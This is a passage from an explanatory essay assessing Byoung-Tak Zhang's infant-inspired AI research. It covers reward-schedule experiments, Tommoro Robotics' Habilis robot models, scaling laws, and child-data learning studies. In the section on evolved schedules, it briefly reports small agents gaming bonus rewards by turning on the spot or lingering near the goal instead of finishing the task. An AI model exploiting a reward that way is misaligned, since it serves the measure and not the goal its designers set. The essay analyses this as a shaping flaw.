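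The 2024 tasks included landing a spacecraft, moving a cart so that the tip of a pole reaches a random point, and reaching with a six-jointed robot arm. The researchers compared their method with sparse rewards throughout, dense rewards throughout, the reverse order, and algorithms that pay the agent for finding new states. They tried three switch times for each task and used at least five runs per setting. In the following table, which includes two of the later mazes, each task has its own scale:

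| Task | Sparse to dense: worst, middle and best switch time | Dense throughout | Sparse throughout | Dense to sparse, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 63.4, 138.7, 168.9 | 139.7 | 142.5 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole | 3.2, 5.3, 14.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 64.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross maze, hardest goal | 57.6, 62.9, 63.6 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 21.9, 23.0, 25.8 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

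With the best switch time, the method wins on every task, and by a wide margin on the robot arm. But this compares the best of three switch times with a single attempt using constant dense rewards. At the middle switch time, the advantage over dense rewards disappears for the lander and nearly disappears for the arm. One switch time for the lander did far worse than using only sparse or only dense rewards. The playroom maze is better evidence, since all three switch times beat dense rewards there.

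Park and colleagues say that the best time to switch falls within the first third of training, like a toddler's critical period, but the settings in the 2024 paper don't support this. The best switch came 40% of the way through training for the lander, 17% for the cart and 12% for the arm. For the lander and the arm, it was also the latest switch tried, so a later one might have done better. The researchers also chose how long training lasted, so "the first third" depends on their choice, whereas a child's development follows its own timetable.

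In the playroom maze, agents that began with sparse rewards wandered more widely, while those with dense rewards took more direct paths. This may be why a sparse phase helps, since wider experience could make the later guidance more useful. The group also proposes a mathematical explanation, that switching from sparse to dense rewards leads training to flatter solutions, where small changes to the network do little harm. Flatter solutions often cope better with new situations. But on the robot arm, the agents that scored zero had flatter solutions than the successful ones. The researchers suggest that those agents had stopped learning. That may be right, but then flatness alone is a poor guide to what an agent has learned.

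### A search for better schedules

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used evolutionary algorithms to search for the reward schedule. The agents always received the reward for completing the task. They could also earn three small bonuses, modeled on what drives newborns, older infants and adolescents. "Agency" rewarded any action that changed the agent's position, direction or what it carried, "novelty" rewarded visiting unfamiliar states, and "reactivity" rewarded being near the goal. The algorithms varied how the bonuses were weighted over the course of training and kept the schedules whose agents did best. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten new agents on each winning schedule.

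The experiments used two small grid worlds, one with a key and a locked door and one with several rooms. The task reward alone gave average scores of 0.668 and 0.871. The best evolved schedules reached 0.744 and 0.902. A hand-made schedule that followed the biological order, from agency to novelty to reactivity, scored 0 on both.

On the first task, the reverse order and equal weights also scored 0, so the developmental order's zero is weak evidence against it. The bonuses themselves are a likely cause of the zeros. An agent can earn agency points by turning on the spot and reactivity points by standing near the goal, and it stops earning them when it finishes the task. Potential-based shaping prevents this problem. The second task is better evidence about order, because the reverse schedule scored 0.628 there.

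The evolved schedules all began with novelty, and the best one on each task later shifted toward reactivity. This resembles the order Zhang's group recommends, exploration first and guidance later, but without the newborn's stage. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On the second task, the best score came from the first batch of random schedules, so evolution brought no improvement.

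### Infants or ordinary curriculum design

Curriculum learning means training a program on material or rewards in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The sparse-to-dense method is a curriculum that reverses the usual order by withholding the hints at first, so the 2022 workshop paper called it an "anti-curriculum". Its gains probably owe little to anything specific to infants, since they also appear with a spacecraft and a robot arm, which lack a child's body and senses. The 2024 paper also cites earlier work on going from the general to the specific, including a 1994 paper by Zhang about selecting training examples.

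In the 2025 paper, the group compares its method to Edward Tolman's maze experiments, in which rats that first explored without food did better than the others once food appeared. The comparison also suggests that the principle of exploring first applies to learning in general.

The analogy with toddlers is also loose enough to fit different designs. In 2021 the researchers stressed that parents guide children from birth, and in 2024 that toddlers start with sparse feedback. Both describe part of childhood, but they suggest different training schedules. Engineers also have reasons to try other orders. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), a study of self-driving, first trains a teacher on dense rewards and then passes the teacher's knowledge to a learner with sparse rewards, because a policy that does well on dense rewards may do badly on the real goal.

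Infants may still be a good source of ideas, and delaying guidance seems to be a useful one. To show that infants offer more than ideas, researchers would have to derive a schedule for guidance from data on children before training begins, then compare it with schedules tuned equally carefully without reference to children. They would also need to test an agent that explores out of curiosity first and gets dense rewards later, since curious exploration is closer to a toddler's free play than waiting for a rare reward is. The group's main comparisons include curiosity and dense rewards separately, but not one after the other.

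## Robots, foundation models and the disagreement over scaling, to 2026

By 2026 Zhang had moved from simulated toddlers to factory robots. He heads Tommoro Robotics, which grew out of his university laboratory, and chairs the industry ministry's K-Humanoid Alliance. The company develops robot foundation models under the name Habilis. These are large models trained on broad robot data and then adapted to many tasks. In September the company won government money to build a model that can run humanoids of different designs, ZDNet Korea reported.

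In June 2026, Zhang told Jin that he thinks AI has advanced far more in the last ten years than in the sixty before. He credits data from the internet, more computing power, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). He also said that, in a way, the first people AI put out of work were the AI researchers who stuck to writing rules by hand.

Zhang thinks generative AI still lacks most of what the human senses take in, because it has learned from what people had already digitized, mainly text and some still images. He expects physical AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, to fill the gap. He told Jin that to build it, developers have to collect all the data and train on it, which takes enormous capital.

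Zhang's complaint is the same as in 2020, but his remedy has changed. His laboratory used to stress that infants learn from little data. In a September talk reported by Park Hee-beom (2026) in *Professor Byoung-Tak Zhang: "Physical AI Is Just Beginning"*, he said that the bottleneck was good data on behavior rather than the model. He wants South Korea to invest more in "data factories", which Jin (2026), in *A Report Card on Korean Physical AI from Six Experts*, describes as infrastructure for collecting movement, sight and touch data in bulk. At the same event, Kim Min-pyo, who runs Doosan Robotics, said that robot makers can't simply repeat what language model developers did, because those developers could use text already on the internet, while robot companies have to produce their own data.

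### How Habilis learns

*Habilis-β* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained one of its models. Zhang was an adviser. The model takes camera images, the state of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and produces a short sequence of movements. It combines a vision-language model, already trained to relate pictures to words, with an "action expert" that learns to produce the movements.

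The action expert first learns from what the team calls play data. People steer a robot by remote control and handle objects without a set task, so the recordings include fumbles, second grips and small corrections. The model uses these unlabeled recordings, without instructions, to learn how objects behave when a gripper touches them.

It then trains on about ten hours of demonstrations of the target job. The operator repeats the job without resetting the scene, so the model also learns to cope with the mess each round leaves. In most robot datasets, each recording ends when the task succeeds, and someone resets the scene. Software speeds up the stretches where the gripper is only traveling and leaves the delicate parts slower.

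The action expert produces movements by starting from random noise. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with noise ε:

x = τε + (1 − τ)a

The number τ runs from almost 0, which is nearly all movement, to 1, which is all noise. The network receives the mixture x, the images and usually the instruction, and predicts the direction from the movement to the noise, ε − a. Suppose the demonstrated movement is 4 centimeters and the noise is 1. Halfway between them, x is 2.5 and the correct prediction is 1 − 4 = −3. To generate a movement, the trained network starts at the noise and subtracts the predicted direction, which gives 1 − (−3) = 4. Real predictions are imperfect, so the network takes ten or more small steps. In a last stage of training, a copy of the network learns to reach the same result in two steps, which lets the robot check its surroundings more often.

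In the main test, a humanoid picked items from two bins and dropped them into boxes passing on a conveyor. Kang and colleagues compared their model with π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 under a one-hour protocol:

| Model | Training data for the task | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46 | 19.6% |
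| π0.5 | Play and repeated tasks | 79 | 95 | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 54 | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and repeated tasks | 63 | 78 | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and repeated tasks, sped up | 124 | 137 | 82.7% |

Habilis-β's reported 6.5-fold lead over π0.5 shrinks by more than half when π0.5 is given the same kind of data, which fits Zhang's remark about the bottleneck. The rest of the lead is hard to attribute because only Habilis-β had the sped-up demonstrations. In simulation, speeding up the demonstrations raised Habilis-β's rate from 251 to 573 tasks an hour, but failures then forced a reset every 39 seconds instead of every 72.

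An intervention every 137 seconds means about 26 an hour. The headline of Edaily's *Physical AI Has to Last 10 Hours or More to Be Industrial* (2026) sets a much higher standard. The company's next model, Habilis Brain 0, came out in October. *Tommoro Robotics Unveils the Robot Foundation Model "Habilis Brain 0"* (Jin, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 99.55% of trials on a simulated benchmark and made 400 successful picks in a row on a real humanoid. That is a big improvement, although a robot that failed once in 400 picks on average would still make 400 in a row more than a third of the time. Zhang said that industrial robots need stability over repeated work and the ability to handle change, as well as a high success rate.

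### How much of the infant is left

| | The infant program | Habilis-β |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Simulated toddler or robot | Humanoid robot |
| Senses | Sight, hearing, touch | Cameras and joint positions |
| Who chooses the actions in training | The learner | A human operator |
| Order of learning | From sensing and moving to symbols | Play, then the task, then compression |
| Learning after training | Throughout life | None yet |

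Habilis-β keeps the body and the close link between perception and action from Zhang's program, but only some of the senses. It has no sense of touch, so Zhang's complaint that AI ignores most sensory information applies to his own company's model. Kang and colleagues plan to add touch and also list continual learning as future work.

Habilis-β's training on "play" is less childlike than the word suggests, because the model copies recordings of actions that adults chose, whereas a toddler chooses to drop a spoon and sees what happens. The training order, play before goals, matches the order Zhang's group recommended after its toddler experiments. But developers of language models also train broadly first and narrowly later, and the paper does not test the reverse order.

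Habilis-β is best described as scaling applied to robot data. It uses only ten hours of demonstrations, which a defender could call infant-like efficiency, but it also uses a large collection of play data and a vision-language model that had already learned from far more pictures and text than a child sees. Kang and colleagues expect the model's remaining weaknesses to shrink with "continued scaling and engineering progress".

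The SNU Biointelligence Lab still aims to build robots that learn through sensing and moving and adapt throughout their lives, and "self-motivated" AI that finds its own problems to solve. Such learners would be harder to make safe than fixed models, which engineers can test before deployment. A robot that keeps learning may later behave differently than it did in testing, and one that picks its own problems is even less predictable. Kang and colleagues mention "safe online adaptation" as a goal but don't explain what would make it safe.

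### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the classic argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the general methods, search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest.

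A schedule of stages taken from child psychology looks like the sort of thing he warned against. It may help a small agent in a maze but become useless, or even harmful, once a larger agent can work out its own way of learning.

Scaling also has the advantage of being predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the prediction error L of language models with this formula:

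L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. With their estimate of 0.28 for β, halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-analyzed the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a higher β, which lowers the figure to about 7. Developers can therefore plan improvements in advance, but those improvements require more data than any child could get through.

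The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Developers built these systems using reinforcement learning and tools as well as scale, but without a body or anything like a childhood.

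### Which of Zhang's claims this damages

Recent results cast doubt on the claim that human-level intelligence requires bodily experience, at least if "human-level" includes research mathematics. A system without a body has now helped to do something that the best human mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. This model is also much harder to dismiss as a specialist than AlphaGo, which played only one board game, because it completes freelance projects in many fields.

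Someone sympathetic to Zhang could reply that Claude learned from text written by people with bodies, and so got the benefits of embodiment secondhand. This is plausible, since descriptions of falling cups and heavy boxes contain a lot of physics. But if secondhand experience is enough, the learner doesn't need a body of its own, and Zhang's argument was supposed to show that it does.

These results do not weaken Zhang's claims about physical skill. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that people can deliver through a computer, so it leaves out cooking, nursing and plumbing. A proof in number theory does not show whether a machine can grasp a wet glass. If Moravec's paradox holds, machines should master mathematics before housework.

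The results don't measure data efficiency either. A model can perform very well and still have needed thousands of times more text than a person reads in a lifetime. This matters more in robotics than in language, because text is plentiful but a robot company has to pay for each hour of demonstrations.

Sutton's lesson is also partly compatible with Zhang's program. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argue that future agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because human data will run short. They agree with Zhang that acting matters for learning, but disagree with him over whether engineers should copy the particular path children take.

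### General-purpose robots in 2026

Robotics is a better place to compare the two approaches, since everyone there accepts that the system needs a body. So far the field has mostly chosen more data. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. A child awake twelve hours a day would take more than 22 years to experience that many hours. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* combines human demonstrations with data from robots working on their own, so it learns partly from robots' actions, as an infant learns partly from its own.

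But the amount of data isn't all that matters. *Ψ₀* (Wei, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid model that beat rivals by over 40% in overall success rate, though the rivals were pre-trained on more than ten times as much data. This supports Zhang's old interest in efficiency and his newer claim that good behavior data are the bottleneck. It is weaker support for copying infants, because any engineer would try choosing better training data.

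Robots' hands are improving too. Genesis AI showed its GENE-26.5 model cooking, assembling wire harnesses and solving a Rubik's Cube, according to eWeek's *Genesis AI Unveils 'Robot Brain' to Give Humanoids a Human Touch*. A buyer can't learn from such demonstrations how often the robot fails. In *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026), executives said that backflips are a misleading sign of progress and that robots were only getting close to mastering door handles.

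The roboticist Ken Goldberg said early in 2026 that robots would need several more years to do most of what electricians, mechanics and plumbers do (Asia Business Daily, *Robots and Humans Are Complementary*). Tang Jian, technology chief of a Chinese robot center, said that humanoids would be working regularly in industry within about a year (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *Physical AI Robots to Work Full-Time in 2027*). The two forecasts are compatible because a factory can arrange a job around a robot's weaknesses, whereas a plumber has to deal with the conditions in each building.

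### Learning from a child's share of data

Researchers can test the claim about efficiency more directly by giving a machine roughly what a child gets. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one Australian boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking hours during that period. The program learned to give high scores to video frames paired with the words spoken at the time, and low scores to mismatched pairs. When it had to pick the picture that matched a word, such as "ball", from four options, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, got 67%.

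That is impressive for so little data, though the test covered just 22 common words and used images from the same boy's recordings. The result shows that a child's experience is good training material, as Zhang has long thought, but it also counts against his approach because the program learned only by watching. The boy had done the crawling, reaching and looking, and the program benefited from his choices without making any itself.

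In *The BabyView dataset* (2024), Long and colleagues trained models on hundreds of hours of video from young children's head cameras. Performance improved with more data but stayed below that of models trained on curated collections, especially in vision. In *BabyVLM* (2025), Wang and colleagues got better results by rewriting the captions of existing picture collections in a simpler, child-directed style than by using head-camera recordings alone.

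The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits entrants to training language models on 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the early teens. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues report that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, so today's language models probably use text very inefficiently. The winners succeeded by changing the network and its training. Many teams also tried curriculum learning, the approach closest to Zhang's stages, but it mostly failed.

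Adding images to training text has brought limited gains. Hu and colleagues report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that no entry in the track for images and text beat the organizers' baselines. Zhuang and colleagues found in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) that images helped, but almost only when text was scarce, and richer text sometimes canceled the benefit. Hu and colleagues also found that entries using more computing power tended to do better, so scale matters even when the data are fixed. The 2025 challenge limited how many times a program could go over its data and added a track in which it could learn by interacting with another model.

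Seeing a dog may therefore help a learner that has heard "dog" five times but add little for one that has read the word a million times. The senses would then reduce the amount of data a learner needs, a more modest role than Zhang gives them. But none of these studies tests a learner that moves around and chooses what to look at, so they leave his claim about action open.

### LeCun and Tenenbaum

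Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with Zhang that text is not enough for human-level AI, but not that children learn from little data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as the text used to train the largest language models. On this view, a machine should start by watching an enormous amount of video.

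In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, LeCun and colleagues trained a model on over a million hours of internet video. After they trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The model learned from robot data only briefly, at the end of training, whereas in Zhang's account learning involves a body from the start.

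Josh Tenenbaum, who spoke at the BabyMind workshop, puts more weight on what infants have before they learn anything. With Lake, Ullman and Gershman, he argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need early-developing knowledge of objects and of other people's goals, something like a mental physics engine. If he is right, a robot without such knowledge could learn slowly even over years in a playroom. Orhan and Lake (2024) offer some evidence against this in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They trained general-purpose networks on children's head-camera video, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. However, Tenenbaum's argument is mainly about knowledge such as knowing that a cup will fall,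 which is harder than recognizing the cup.
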